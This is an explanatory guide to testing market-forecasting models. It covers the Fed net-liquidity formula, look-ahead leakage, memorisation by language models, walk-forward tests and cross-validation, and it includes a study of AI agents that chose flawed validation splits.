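In mid-July 2022, Fed assets were about $8.9 trillion, the Treasury's account about $0.65 trillion and reverse repo about $2.15 trillion. With these figures the formula gives roughly 3,900, close to the index at the time. People sharing it warned that it fitted badly before January 2022 and would probably stop working at some point.

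The Federal Reserve's *Factors Affecting Reserve Balances of Depository Institutions* (2026) contains all the inputs for 19 August 2026. Total assets were $6,745.7 billion and the Treasury's account held $936.4 billion. Reverse repo with domestic counterparties, the part that the formula uses, was only $0.3 billion. Net liquidity was therefore $5,809 billion, and the fair value is 5,809/1.1 − 1,625, or 3,656. (Including the $373.4 billion of reverse repo with foreign central banks and similar institutions would lower it to about 3,317.)

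Figures for November give almost the same answer. *Assets* (2026), a series from the St. Louis Fed's data service, FRED, puts total assets at $6,758.9 billion on 11 November. *United States* (2026), from the data aggregator TrendForce, puts the Treasury's account at $892.3 billion on 20 November, and TrendForce lists overnight reverse repo at $0.4 billion. Although the dates don't quite match, these figures give a fair value of about 3,700, compared with an S&P 500 near 7,400.

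No plausible change in the inputs would close this gap. For a fair value of 7,400, net liquidity would have to be about $9.9 trillion, more than the Fed's total assets have ever been. Between July 2022 and November 2026, net liquidity fell slightly, from about $6.1 trillion to $5.9 trillion, while the index nearly doubled.

#### What defenders can say

The model has a reasonable mechanism. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fed's Balance Sheet and Quantitative Tightening* explains that the Fed pays for securities by creating bank reserves, the money banks hold at the Fed. When people pay taxes, money moves from banks to the Treasury's account and reserves fall. Lending to the Fed through reverse repo also reduces reserves. Defenders of the model argue that when these flows add cash to the financial system, some of it goes into shares.

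However, net liquidity is a loose measure of that cash. In the August figures, bank reserves were $2,931 billion, about half of the total. Another 42% was banknotes, which people mostly don't use to buy shares. Bank reserves alone don't support the model either, since the Federal Reserve reports that they fell by $367 billion over the year to August 2026. The index was about 6,400 at the start of that year and about 1,000 points higher by November.

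Defenders can also point out that the system changed. In 2022 the reverse repo facility held more than $2 trillion, and flows in and out of it were large. By March 2026 its use was close to zero, which the Federal Reserve (2026) attributes to better returns on Treasury bills and private repo lending. Company profits and enthusiasm for AI may also have raised share prices by more than liquidity lowered them. Both explanations are plausible, but either would mean that two years of data didn't reveal a stable relation. Re-estimating the 1.1 and the 1,625 every year or two would restore a good fit without improving the next forecast.

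A more useful defence would drop the fair value and claim only that changes in net liquidity move the market. That claim can be tested, because the formula implies that an extra $100 billion adds about 91 points to the index two weeks later. Some of the flows are known in advance. For example, the Treasury's account tends to drop at the start of each month, when large Medicare payments go out. Traders would act on such predictable drops early and eliminate any delayed response, so a two-week lag is more believable for unexpected flows. A test should therefore separate unexpected flows from scheduled ones.

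### Global M2 and Bitcoin

A similar claim is that global M2 leads Bitcoin by 10 to 12 weeks. M2 is a broad measure of money that includes cash and most bank deposits, and global M2 is the total for several economies, converted to dollars. Supporters move the M2 line forward on the chart until its turning points match Bitcoin's.

The lag in this claim was chosen by looking at the data. When two series both trend upwards, their correlation is high at almost any lag, because moving a straight line sideways leaves it a straight line. The lag that looks best therefore depends on bumps in the two lines, and two years of data contain very few. Many of the bumps in global M2 come from exchange rates rather than new money, because deposits in euros and yen are worth more dollars when the dollar weakens. Bitcoin's stock-to-flow model, which ties the price level to the scarcity of new coins, has the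 same basic weakness.

The claimed lag between M2 and Bitcoin can be tested by fixing it at, say, 11 weeks and checking whether weekly changes in M2 predict Bitcoin's weekly returns in data from after the lag was fixed. A p-value from the original chart would need a correction for every lag tried, including unpublished ones.

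## Check for information from the future

To find leakage, the analyst has to ask when anyone could first have known each value. It makes sense to follow the data through the model in order, because a leak at an early stage affects every later stage.

### Source data

Economic databases usually file a figure under the period it describes. US inflation for January appears in the January row, although the government publishes it around the middle of February. If a test feeds this row to a model at the end of January, the model uses the figure about two weeks before the market has it, and so appears to predict the market's reaction to the announcement. Dating every figure by its release prevents this.

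Release dates are easy to get slightly wrong. *Stock Forecasting Based on Informational Complexity Representation*, a study of Chinese shares, gives an example in which January's consumer price index enters the model on its release date, 15 February, and December's index is used from 2 January to 14 February. But if the index comes out in the middle of the following month, December's figure isn't available until mid-January, so the example lets in about two weeks of look-ahead. Shorter delays also matter in weekly models. The Federal Reserve publishes Wednesday's balance-sheet figures, which are used to calculate "net liquidity", on Thursday afternoon, so a backtest that trades on them at Wednesday's close uses figures that haven't been published yet.

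Data revisions are harder to spot. Statistical agencies correct GDP and employment figures for years after publication, and most databases keep only the latest version, which draws on information that nobody had at the time. The analyst needs point-in-time data, a record of what each series looked like on each past date. The St. Louis Fed's ALFRED database archives old versions of many US series. If a model fits well on today's figures and poorly on the first published ones, its accuracy came from the revisions.

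Databases of share prices may also leave out companies that later stopped trading. Suppose 10 companies out of 100 collapse and lose 90%, and the rest gain 20%. The average return is 9%, but a database of survivors shows 20%. Rules that buy shares after a large fall benefit most, because the database omits the shares that kept falling. One sign of this problem is that every company has a price on the last day of the sample. Analysts can avoid it by using the list of companies as it stood at the time. In *The Price of Thought*, for example, Chen and Wang (2026) fixed their list of eligible US shares on 29 December 2023 and began trading in January 2024. The problem matters less when forecasting an index, because its published returns already include companies that later left it. But a predictor such as the percentage of members with rising prices will contain information from the future if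 the analyst calculates it from today's members.

### Smoothing, scaling and decomposition

A centred moving average replaces each week's value with the average of that week and its neighbours on both sides. Suppose an index returns +1%, −2% and +4% in three successive weeks. The three-week centred average for the middle week is +1%. At the end of that week, a trader knows the first two returns, which sum to −1%. A trader who also had the average could work out the next week's return by tripling the average to get +3% and subtracting −1%, which gives +4%.

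A regression on this average and the two latest returns will therefore have an R² of 1, even if the returns are pure noise. If the average is the only predictor, R² is 1/3 and the hit rate is about 70%. A trailing average, which covers the current week and the two before it, is uncorrelated with the next return if returns are independent.

A centred average over w weeks gives an R² of 1/w on its own, so a wide window leaks less and is harder to notice. For 13 weeks, the R² is 0.077. If one of the analyst's eight predictors were a 13-week centred average and the other seven were useless, the expected in-sample R² would be about 0.15. If the mistake continued through the 52 later weeks, the expected hit rate would be about 56%, or 29 of the 52 weeks. The analyst got these same two scores, so a single leaked predictor could explain both without any search over models, and the later test would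 not reveal the leak.

Scaling is a milder problem. Subtracting a predictor's full-sample average and dividing by its full-sample standard deviation uses future data, but in ordinary least squares it changes no forecast, because the coefficients adjust to cancel it. It does matter in ridge regression and in threshold rules, such as buying when a price is one standard deviation below its average. If the scaling sets the highest price in the sample to 1, a value of 1 also means that the price will not go higher in the sample. Scaling with a moving window that includes later days leaks future data much as a centred average does. A well-known study that forecast the Dow from Twitter posts scaled its mood scores this way.

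Many forecasting papers make a more elaborate version of the same mistake. They apply a wavelet transform or empirical mode decomposition, which separate a series into fast and slow movements, to the whole price history before splitting it into fitting and test periods. As with a centred average, each day's components usually depend on later prices. Kinlay (2022), in *Forecasting Market Indices Using Stacked Autoencoders & LSTM*, criticises a 2017 paper of this type that claimed 90% to 95% accuracy in forecasting stock indices one day ahead.

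In an informal replication, HackerNoon's *Can a Wavelet Transform & Stacked Auto-Encoders*, a neural network without the wavelet step predicted the direction correctly just over 50% of the time. Transforming the whole series raised this to the mid to high 60s, but transforming only the data available at each step brought it below 50%. A centred average over three to five days would produce about the same inflated accuracy from noise. *Bias effect on predicting market trends with EMD* likewise concluded that the promising results others had reported for market indexes came from preprocessing the entire series.

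Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured the effect more systematically, though on physical series such as wave height and wind speed. Decomposing the whole series first reduced a neural network's errors by up to 91%. When they used only past data at each step, the errors were slightly higher than with no decomposition. The leak works the same way with returns, but the size of its effect will differ because returns are much less predictable than waves. Readers often can't tell which procedure a paper followed. *DSTNet* (2026) notes that the wavelet studies in finance it reviewed don't explicitly address whether their transform uses future data.

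*A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites the finding that each new data point significantly alters the earlier components. The analyst can therefore test for future information by deleting the last ten weeks, repeating the transformation and comparing the remaining values with the originals. Any difference means that later data affected earlier values. *VMDNet* (2025), a model of electricity demand, avoids this by decomposing each input window separately, using only observations available at the end of that window.

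### The target

Smoothing can also make the target easier to predict. An analyst can legitimately train a model on smoothed prices and test it on real ones. But if the analyst smooths the test prices too, the reported error measures how well the model predicts a series that nobody can trade. According to *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026), a study of S&P 500 forecasts, this can lower the reported error by 10 to 20 index points without improving forecasts of actual prices.

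A target can also begin too early. Nguyen (2026), in *corrscore*, describes this bug in a study that forecast correlations between assets. The study should have compared each forecast with correlations calculated from later returns, but its "realized" window ended near the forecast date instead of starting after it. A naive forecast that repeated recent correlations therefore shared many days with the supposed outcome, and it looked decisively better than a real model. Correcting the window reversed the finding. The leak favoured the benchmark here, so leakage can hide a model's skill as well as exaggerate it. Nguyen's software now gives the function that calculates the outcome a start date strictly after the forecast date, and the user can't change it.

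A similar error can occur in weekly data when two sources label weeks differently. If one dates each week by its Monday and the other by its Friday, merging them by date can pair a week's closing value with the price from before that week began. Printing ten rows with the exact start and end of every predictor and target will usually reveal the problem.

### Random splits

Standard machine-learning software often tests a model on randomly chosen rows. When targets overlap, this leaks a lot of information about the test outcomes into the training data, because successive days have nearly the same target and predictor values. If an analyst holds out a random fifth of the days, about 96% of the held-out days have an immediate neighbour in the training data, and the model can do well by reproducing that neighbour's outcome.

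Everesteer, a Budapest company with a market-forecasting platform, measured how much this matters in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki, 2026). The researchers gave AI agents (language models that write and run their own code) futures data with names and dates removed, and asked them to rank contracts by volatility-adjusted return over 20 trading days. Each agent held out some of the data and reported the rank correlation between its forecasts and the outcomes on that data. The researchers then scored each agent's model on four later periods of about a year each.

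Of the 28 runs that held out random days, 26 reported a score more than 0.2 above the later result. Later scores were typically around 0.11, so an overstatement of 0.2 made a model look nearly three times as good as it was. Among the 115 runs that kept the days in time order, the median run reported a score 0.009 below its later result, although three runs had inflated scores that their descriptions didn't explain. When the instructions required a gap between groups of days, no run overstated its score by more than 0.049.

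The agents differed in how often they made the mistake. On comparable prompts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 held out random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in five and Fable 5.1 in none. Anyone who receives a model from an AI agent should therefore ask how the agent chose the validation days. Splitting the data by time doesn't guarantee a representative test, however. In a practice period shortly after the training data, 96% of the models had negative scores, yet 98% had positive scores in all four later periods.

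*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) lists a ban on random splits among the rules its research programme learned from retractions and failed claims. The remedy is to test on later data and leave out training rows whose targets run into the test period. With 13-week returns, this requires a 13-week gap. The analyst's one-week returns don't overlap, so a random split would leak much less, but the model would still learn from weeks after the one it is forecasting.

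### The timing of trades

A trader can't use a signal that depends on Friday's closing price to buy at that price, because the price isn't known until the market has closed. A backtest should use the next price at which somebody could trade. In their backtest, Chen and Wang lag the price data by a day and buy at the market's open.

A worse error is to test a signal against the return of the same week whose data produced it, rather than the next week's return. If a predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the market's return in the same week and zero with the next week's, its R² should be zero, but misaligning the table by one row raises it to 0.25. Delaying every trade by one more period can help detect this error. A slow-moving signal should perform almost as well after the delay, so losing all of its performance suggests a timing error, though some real signals are also short-lived.

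Even a correctly dated price may not be tradable. A day's last trade can take place at the buyer's price or the seller's, so the recorded price bounces between the two. Nikolopoulos includes this bounce in artificial markets with no real predictability, to detect models that profit from reversals nobody could trade.

One test covers most coding errors that let in future information. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones and reruns the simulation. Everything the model receives up to that day must stay byte-for-byte identical. The researchers checked that the test works by planting four kinds of leak. An analyst can run the same test on a spreadsheet of predictors at several cut dates. It can't find revised figures or missing companies, because their effect is already in the earlier rows, so those need inspection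 by hand. If the analyst finds nothing wrong with either method, the R² of 0.15 needs another explanation.

### Models that have already seen the test period

A language model learns from text written up to its training cutoff, including accounts of what markets did. If the cutoff is after 2022, a forecast of 2022 returns from 2022 news may draw on training text about those returns, even if every input predates them.

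Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023. For some dates, it could recall the S&P 500's exact level. They also asked it to forecast whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5% and told it to ignore everything after 2010. It was correct for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% after. For quarters after its real cutoff, accuracy was 40%. The 40% figure is imprecise because it comes from only a few quarters, but chance can't plausibly explain such a large drop.

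Hiding names and dates does not reliably solve the problem either. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the correct quarter and year, from an earnings call with its names, numbers, places and dates removed. It recognised every anonymised call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found predictive content in embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model, so a language model can leak future information even if it is used only to convert news into predictors.

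They also argue that no test inside the training period can show whether a model's forecasts come from skill or memory. A correct forecast may come from either, and a wrong one may come from a model following an instruction to ignore what it has memorised. Memory doesn't always raise accuracy, though. In one study they cite, anonymised headlines produced better forecasts than the originals within the training period, apparently because general knowledge about the companies was a distraction. Tasks whose answers don't depend on later events, such as extracting a company's name from a report, are usually safe.

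In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading systems on GPT-4o in two half-year periods with similar market returns, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. After the cutoff, total returns were 50% to 72% lower and Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower. However, an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from half a year of returns has a standard error of about 1.4, and the five results are not independent because the systems traded the same market with the same model. Li and colleagues also altered the news, prices and indicators that the systems received, and 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. This is consistent with memory, but the same would happen if the systems were insensitive to their inputs for any other reason.

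Their most direct evidence comes from a deliberate leak. They trained two small open models on data from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, while accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

A test that starts after the cutoff avoids the problem, but a good result can still come from something other than skill. Steven Edwards asked GPT-4o to choose stocks in the roles of 100 different investors and tracked the 50 most popular from January 2024. QuantPedia's *Do LLM “Crowds” Produce Investment Signals?* (2026) reports that the portfolio weighted by company size earned 29.5% a year over 561 trading days, against 15.3% for an S&P 500 fund. A single neutral prompt produced 92% of the same stocks. Edwards attributes the gain mostly to large technology companies, which did very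 well in that period, and not to skill in choosing stocks.

Such tests also go out of date. *Hindcast* (2026) points out that a question about events after the training cutoff of this year's models will be in the training data of next year's. GPT-4o's training data ended before 2024, but the recent models that Chen and Wang tested on 2024 were almost certainly trained on data from that year. Chen and Wang removed names and dates from some of the news and acknowledge that this can't rule out memory of the events. They mainly tested whether extra reasoning improves returns, and comparing a model with itself probably cancels some of the effect of memory. They found no material benefit in any of their nine full-year comparisons.

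A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what it has seen. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the Federal Reserve documents in one open model's training text ended in November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) estimates the actual cutoff by questioning four models about 2,226 dated facts, including 540 share prices. An analyst can run a smaller version of this test on the series being forecast. Recalling values from after the stated cutoff would prove a leak, but failing to recall them doesn't rule one out, because another prompt might bring them out.

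Some researchers train models only on text from before a fixed date, so they can test them on past periods after that date. Others record forecasts before the outcome exists, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with economic statistics before their official release. Live forecasts are the most convincing, but weekly returns give only 52 observations a year, and by then a newer model has usually replaced the one being tested.

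Forecasting models pretrained on large collections of numerical series need the same check, even if the collection leaves out the series being forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that one series can contain information about another's future. Training a model on European share indices up to 2024, for example, indirectly exposes it to most of the large moves in the S&P 500 in 2023. The test period should therefore begin after the latest date in any of the pretraining series.

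## Test on later data with a hold-out and a walk-forward test

The analyst can next check whether the model can forecast weeks that had no influence on it, by testing it once on a hold-out or by refitting it at regular intervals in a walk-forward test.

### How much to hold out, and what to freeze

Holding out more weeks gives a more precise test of the forecasts but leaves fewer weeks for estimating the coefficients. The table shows this trade-off for 156 weeks and eight predictors. The third column is the out-of-sample R² lost to estimation error, which is roughly the number of predictors divided by the number of fitting weeks. The last column is the standard error of the hit rate, which is 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of weeks held out.

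| Weeks for fitting | Weeks held out | R² lost to estimation error | Standard error of the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 26 | 0.06 | 9.8 points |
| 104 | 52 | 0.08 | 6.9 points |
| 78 | 78 | 0.10 | 5.7 points |
| 52 | 104 | 0.15 | 4.9 points |

Holding out the last third of the data is a reasonable compromise. It can expose a badly wrong model, but it can hardly distinguish a true hit rate of 55% from one of 50%. Using fewer predictors helps more than changing where the data are split. With two predictors and 104 weeks for fitting, the estimation loss is only about 0.02.

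Before opening the hold-out, the analyst should write down everything that could affect the result: the predictors with their lags and transformations, the fitting method, the dates, the benchmark and the score used to judge the model. The analyst should also write down which result would count as failure. If the analyst would blame a hit rate of 48% on an unusual year, the test cannot count against the model.

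In Nikolopoulos's formal version of this requirement, the test is separate from the search only if every step, from preprocessing to model choice, uses in-sample data alone. When that holds and returns are unpredictable, the best in-sample result keeps growing as the analyst tries more versions, but the chosen version's result on later data stays about as large as if the analyst had tried just one.

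### Scoring the forecasts

In symbols, the definition of out-of-sample R² is:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − Σ(r − f)² / Σ(r − b)²

Here r is the actual return in a week, f is the model's forecast and b is the benchmark forecast, the average return so far. If the model forecasts price levels, b is the last known price. The table shows the calculation for four weeks, with returns and forecasts in per cent.

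| Week | Return | Model | Average so far | Model's squared error | Benchmark's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +0.20 | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| 106 | −2.0 | +0.4 | +0.21 | 5.76 | 4.88 |
| 107 | +0.5 | −0.7 | +0.19 | 1.44 | 0.10 |
| 108 | +3.0 | +1.0 | +0.19 | 4.00 | 7.90 |
| Total | | | | 12.01 | 14.57 |

Out-of-sample R² is 1 − 12.01/14.57, or 18%, even though the model got the direction right in only two of the four weeks. Without week 108, R² would be −20%. A 52-week test is steadier, but luck still typically moves R² by 8 percentage points in either direction. A useless model the same size as the analyst's has an expected R² of −8%, so it will score above zero about one time in six.

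A weak benchmark makes a model look good. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, forecast monthly returns on individual US shares and used zero as the benchmark, because the past average of a single share is so noisy that it forecasts worse than zero. The R² of all their methods rose by about three percentage points when measured against past averages, while their best models reached only 0.4% against zero. For a broad index, the past average is a sensible benchmark, and because it needs no predictors, the analyst can calculate it from decades of returns instead of two years.

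Hit rates also need a benchmark. Stock indices rise in more than half of all weeks, so the natural one is a forecast of "up" every week. If the index rose in 30 of the analyst's 52 later weeks, which would be ordinary, that forecast would beat the model's 29 correct forecasts.

In a thesis on weekly Bitcoin returns, *Macro-Financial Signals and On Chain Fundamentals in Bitcoin Predictability*, Belguenani (2026) tested four sets of predictors with both a linear model and a tree-based one. The data covered 678 weeks from 2013 to 2025, and Belguenani fixed the design of the test before seeing any results. Each of the eight combinations produced 510 forecasts, and none beat using the average return over the preceding window as the forecast. Adding US economic and financial indicators made the linear forecasts significantly worse (p = 0.012) and made no clear difference to the tree-based ones.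 Many earlier studies had found in-sample links between these indicators and Bitcoin. Such links may exist, but on this evidence they are too weak to offset the error added by estimating them.

### A hold-out works once

Suppose an analyst's first model gets 25 of 52 held-out weeks right. The analyst drops two predictors and gets 27, then changes a lag and gets 29. The 29 is not an out-of-sample result, because the hold-out has influenced the choice of model and so become part of the fitting data. Among useless models with unrelated forecasts, the better of two gets an average of 28 of 52 weeks right, and the best of five about 30. After using a hold-out, the analyst can add it to the fitting data and wait for new weeks to test on.

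People also contaminate hold-outs without running the model on them. CXO Advisory's *Measuring Investment Strategy Snooping Bias* mentions building a strategy on other people's work as one way this happens. A predictor that became popular because it did well last year will also do well in a hold-out that covers last year. Similarly, an analyst who remembers a year of rising technology shares may favour predictors that would have caught the rise.

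Dated forecasts published in advance avoid both problems, because nobody can fit a model to returns that don't exist yet. Each forecast should include its date, the period it covers and a numerical prediction. The forecaster has to keep every forecast on the record, since otherwise someone could run 30 anonymous accounts and delete the 29 that did worst. A forecaster who wants to keep the forecasts private can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which lets others check later that the file hasn't changed without revealing its contents now.

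If waiting a year is impractical, a plan fixed in advance gives some of the same protection on historical data. Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin (2026), in *Equity Strategy Backtesting*, tested a score that their company, Minerva, uses to grade trading strategies. In simulated markets, the score ranked a strategy with real skill above one without it about 99% of the time. They then specified a test on real market data they hadn't used to develop the score, and ran it once. The rank correlation between the score and later performance was 0.013, with a p-value of 0.40. They point out that few of the strategies in that test had any real advantage. A company has little incentive to publish a weak result about its own product, and without the plan it would have been easy to keep trying other periods until one gave a better result.

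### The walk-forward test, step by step

A single hold-out tests one set of coefficients, but most people who use a forecasting model refit it as new data arrive. A walk-forward test imitates this and so tests the whole procedure. It is common enough in finance that, according to the textbook chapter *Backtesting with Historical Market Data*, people often use "backtest" to mean a walk-forward test. For the analyst, with 156 weeks of data, a first window of 104 weeks and a refit every four weeks, it works as follows:

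1. Write down the full procedure, including how it chooses any settings.
2. Fit the model to weeks 1 to 104.
3. At the end of week 104, forecast week 105. Forecast weeks 106, 107 and 108 in the same way, each from the predictor values available one week earlier, without changing the coefficients.
4. Save each forecast next to the benchmark's forecast and the actual return.
5. At the end of week 108, refit the model with the four new weeks included and forecast weeks 109 to 112.
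6. Continue until the fit at the end of week 152 has forecast weeks 153 to 156. This takes 13 fits, counting the first, and yields 52 forecasts.
7. Calculate one out-of-sample R² and one hit rate from all 52 forecasts.

In the last step, averaging separate R² values for the 13 four-week blocks can give a misleading result. A block in which the outcome varies little has a very small denominator, so its R² can be negative and large enough to dominate the average.

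The analyst's 29 correct directions come from these 52 forecasts. The whole test covers one year in one market, so it doesn't provide 13 independent pieces of evidence. The refits are still informative, because a predictor whose coefficient keeps changing sign is probably fitting noise. A coefficient that stays the same is weaker evidence for the predictor, because each fit shares nearly all of its data with the previous one.

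#### Put the tuning inside each window

At each refit, the analyst has to retune any tuned settings using only the data in that refit's window. With ridge regression, for example, the analyst could start the first refit by fitting the model to weeks 1 to 78 with several penalties, pick the one that best forecasts weeks 79 to 104, and then refit with that penalty to all 104 weeks. Four weeks later, the same steps might lead to a different penalty, which the test should then use.

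The choice among the 40 versions should also use only data available at the time. The analyst can choose once, from the first 104 weeks, or choose again at every refit. If the analyst instead picks the version that fits best over all 156 weeks, the walk-forward test is not valid, even if every individual fit uses only past data, because the choice has already used the test weeks.

#### Expanding and rolling windows

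With an expanding window, every fit uses all the data from week 1 onwards, so the last fit in the analyst's test uses weeks 1 to 152. A rolling window keeps a fixed length by dropping the oldest weeks, so the last fit uses weeks 49 to 152.

An expanding window reduces estimation error. Across the 13 fits, estimating the eight coefficients lowers R² by an average of about 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for a rolling window of 104 weeks. But a rolling window adapts faster if the market changes. If a relation broke down after week 60, the weeks before the break would still make up 39% of the final expanding window but only 12% of the final rolling one.

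With so little data, an expanding window is usually the better default, because it uses every past week to estimate the eight coefficients. A rolling window makes more sense when the history is long or there is a specific reason to expect a structural break. The analyst should choose the window before looking at the forecasts, because trying several lengths and keeping the best one is another way to overfit.

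#### Drop rows whose outcomes aren't known yet

Suppose the target is the return over the next h weeks. A training row from week t contains a return that ends in week t + h, so a model fitted at the end of week T can use that row only if t + h ≤ T. Removing the other rows is called purging. For four-week returns and a fit at the end of week 108, the newest usable row is from week 104, and its target covers weeks 105 to 108. For the analyst's one-week returns, the newest usable row is from week 107.

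Trading rules that hold positions may need an additional gap. If a rule opens a position in the fitting period and still holds it when the test begins, part of the test result comes from a decision made on the fitting data. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026) therefore leaves a gap between each fitting window and its test window, and resets the rule's internal state. A strategy has to pass in a majority of the test windows, and is rejected if it has a catastrophic result in any window.

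### Cross-validation

Cross-validation on 156 weeks of data produces a forecast for every week, whereas a walk-forward test produces forecasts for only 52. In K-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into K parts, holds out each part in turn and fits the model to the rest. With six blocks of 26 consecutive weeks, each fit uses 130 weeks, and every week gets one forecast from a model that wasn't fitted to it. However, most of the forecasts come from models fitted partly to later data, which a real forecaster could not have had.

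*A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that ordinary K-fold cross-validation, even with randomly chosen rows, can be valid for purely autoregressive models, which forecast a series only from its own past values. The series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and the model's errors must be uncorrelated. Correlated errors suggest that the model has left out relevant past values. Software for the method therefore runs a Ljung-Box test, which looks for correlation at several lags at once. If the test finds any, the documentation in Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model* warns against using the cross-validated errors, because they may be too low.

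The analyst's model doesn't meet these conditions because it uses outside predictors, such as interest rates and trading volume, which the result doesn't cover. The Ljung-Box test doesn't help much either, because weekly returns are nearly uncorrelated to begin with, so even a bad model will usually pass.

Even for autoregressions, cross-validation has a small-sample bias. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, splits the return in a held-out week into a predictable part and a surprise. The squared forecast error is then

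surprise² + 2 × surprise × (predictable part − forecast) + (predictable part − forecast)²

The first term is the same for every model, and the last measures how good the forecast is. Cross-validation therefore ranks models correctly on average only if the middle term averages zero. But this week's return is also a predictor in next week's row, so if that row is in the training data, this week's surprise has influenced the coefficients and may be correlated with the forecast. The final week of the sample avoids this problem because all of its training data come earlier, as they do for every forecast in a walk-forward test.

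Lusompa proves that the bias exists but not that it is large, and the bias disappears as the sample grows. It is probably small for weekly returns, which depend little on their own past, and random error is likely to be a bigger problem. *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) points out that proofs about large samples don't show how much cross-validation results vary in small ones.

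Experiments partly support cross-validation. Bergmeir and Benítez, in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, compared six ways of choosing between forecasting models on simulated and real series. They found that the theoretical flaws of cross-validation did no practical harm, and that choosing models by cross-validation was more reliable than choosing them by a test on the last part of the series. They recommend using blocks of consecutive observations, but their series were all stationary. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020), in *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models*, also found that blocked cross-validation works for stationary series, but for non-stationary series the most accurate estimates came from hold-outs repeated over several test periods. Because market relations often change, repeated hold-outs seem safer for a final test.

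#### Combinatorial purged cross-validation

In 2018, Marcos López de Prado proposed a more elaborate scheme called combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV), which holds out several blocks at a time, in every possible combination. With six blocks of 26 weeks, there are 15 ways to hold out two. Each block is in the test set for five of the 15, so the forecasts can be assembled into five complete sets of forecasts for the 156 weeks. The analyst then sees a range of results instead of a single one.

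In CPCV, training data can lie on both sides of a test block, so gaps are needed on both sides. Purging removes training rows whose targets overlap the test block. An embargo removes some training rows just after the block, where a predictor such as a 13-week average return would still include returns from the test block.

*Backtest Overfitting in the Machine Learning Era* (Arian, Norouzi Mobarekeh and Seco, 2024) compared combinatorial purged cross-validation (CPCV) with K-fold, purged K-fold and walk-forward tests on simulated prices with changing volatility, sudden jumps and regime shifts. The study measured how often the version that looked best in-sample fell below the median out-of-sample. CPCV had the lowest rate, while walk-forward tests did worst and varied most over time.

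This is good evidence that averaging over many splits gives steadier results than a single path through the data. But the simulated market ran on fixed rules, so later data were as suitable for training as earlier data. In a real market, patterns can disappear, and testing a model trained on data from both before and after the test block doesn't measure how a forecaster would have coped with the change. The five histories also contain the same 156 returns, so they are far from independent. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (2019) makes this criticism of a closely related procedure, whose test sets are highly correlated.

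Cross-validation is therefore most useful during development. The analyst could use blocked cross-validation or CPCV on the first 104 weeks to choose a version, and keep the last 52 weeks for the walk-forward test.

### Does splitting waste too much data?

Some econometricians think that researchers rely on out-of-sample tests too much. Predictors often pass in-sample tests and then fail out-of-sample ones. Inoue and Kilian (2005), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that the main reason is often the out-of-sample test's low statistical power, rather than a spurious in-sample result, which is the usual explanation. The out-of-sample test uses only part of the data to evaluate the model, so it is less likely to detect a relation that exists.

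Testing only on held-out data can greatly reduce statistical power. Suppose a predictor has a true correlation of 0.1 with the next week's return, which would be remarkably high. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect it about 35% of the time with all 156 weeks, but only 18% of the time with the last 52, even if the coefficient were known in advance. Failure in a one-year test is therefore weak evidence that a relation doesn't exist.

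Diebold (2015) argues in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that splitting the sample doesn't reliably prevent overfitting. He complains that researchers now use the standard test for comparing forecasts, which he co-invented, to compare models on data they already have. Someone who has the whole sample can keep adjusting the model until it passes the "out-of-sample" part. He prefers comparisons that use the full sample and penalise extra parameters, though he considers split-sample results useful for seeing how models performed in particular episodes.

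Both arguments are strongest when a researcher compares a few models specified in advance, because an in-sample test then gives a correct p-value and uses more data. The arguments are weaker for the analyst, who picked the best of 40 versions, which makes the ordinary in-sample p-value wrong. Correcting it requires knowing how many versions the analyst tried and how similar they were, and the count should include every idea that other people discarded first. A test on data from the weeks after the analyst's choice doesn't require this information. Diebold's complaint applies only to data that the researcher could have looked at, so it doesn't affect forecasts made before the outcome.

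Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, combines in-sample and out-of-sample errors, weighting them to keep the estimate of future accuracy unbiased. For a stationary series, this estimate varies less than the usual out-of-sample estimate, which makes tests more powerful. However, the theory covers a model specified in advance. If the analyst selected the model for its small in-sample errors, including those errors reintroduces the selection bias.

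### The split date and the score can change the winner

If the analyst's test had started in week 90 or 120 instead of week 105, the result would have been different. Someone who tries several start dates can report the one with the best result. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) shows that choosing the date this way makes standard tests indicate predictability far too often, especially when the chosen test period is short. By a rough calculation, if someone tests a useless forecasting rule on 156 weeks of data and tries every start date that leaves between 16 and 140 weeks for testing, at least one date will give a p-value below 5% in about one case in five.

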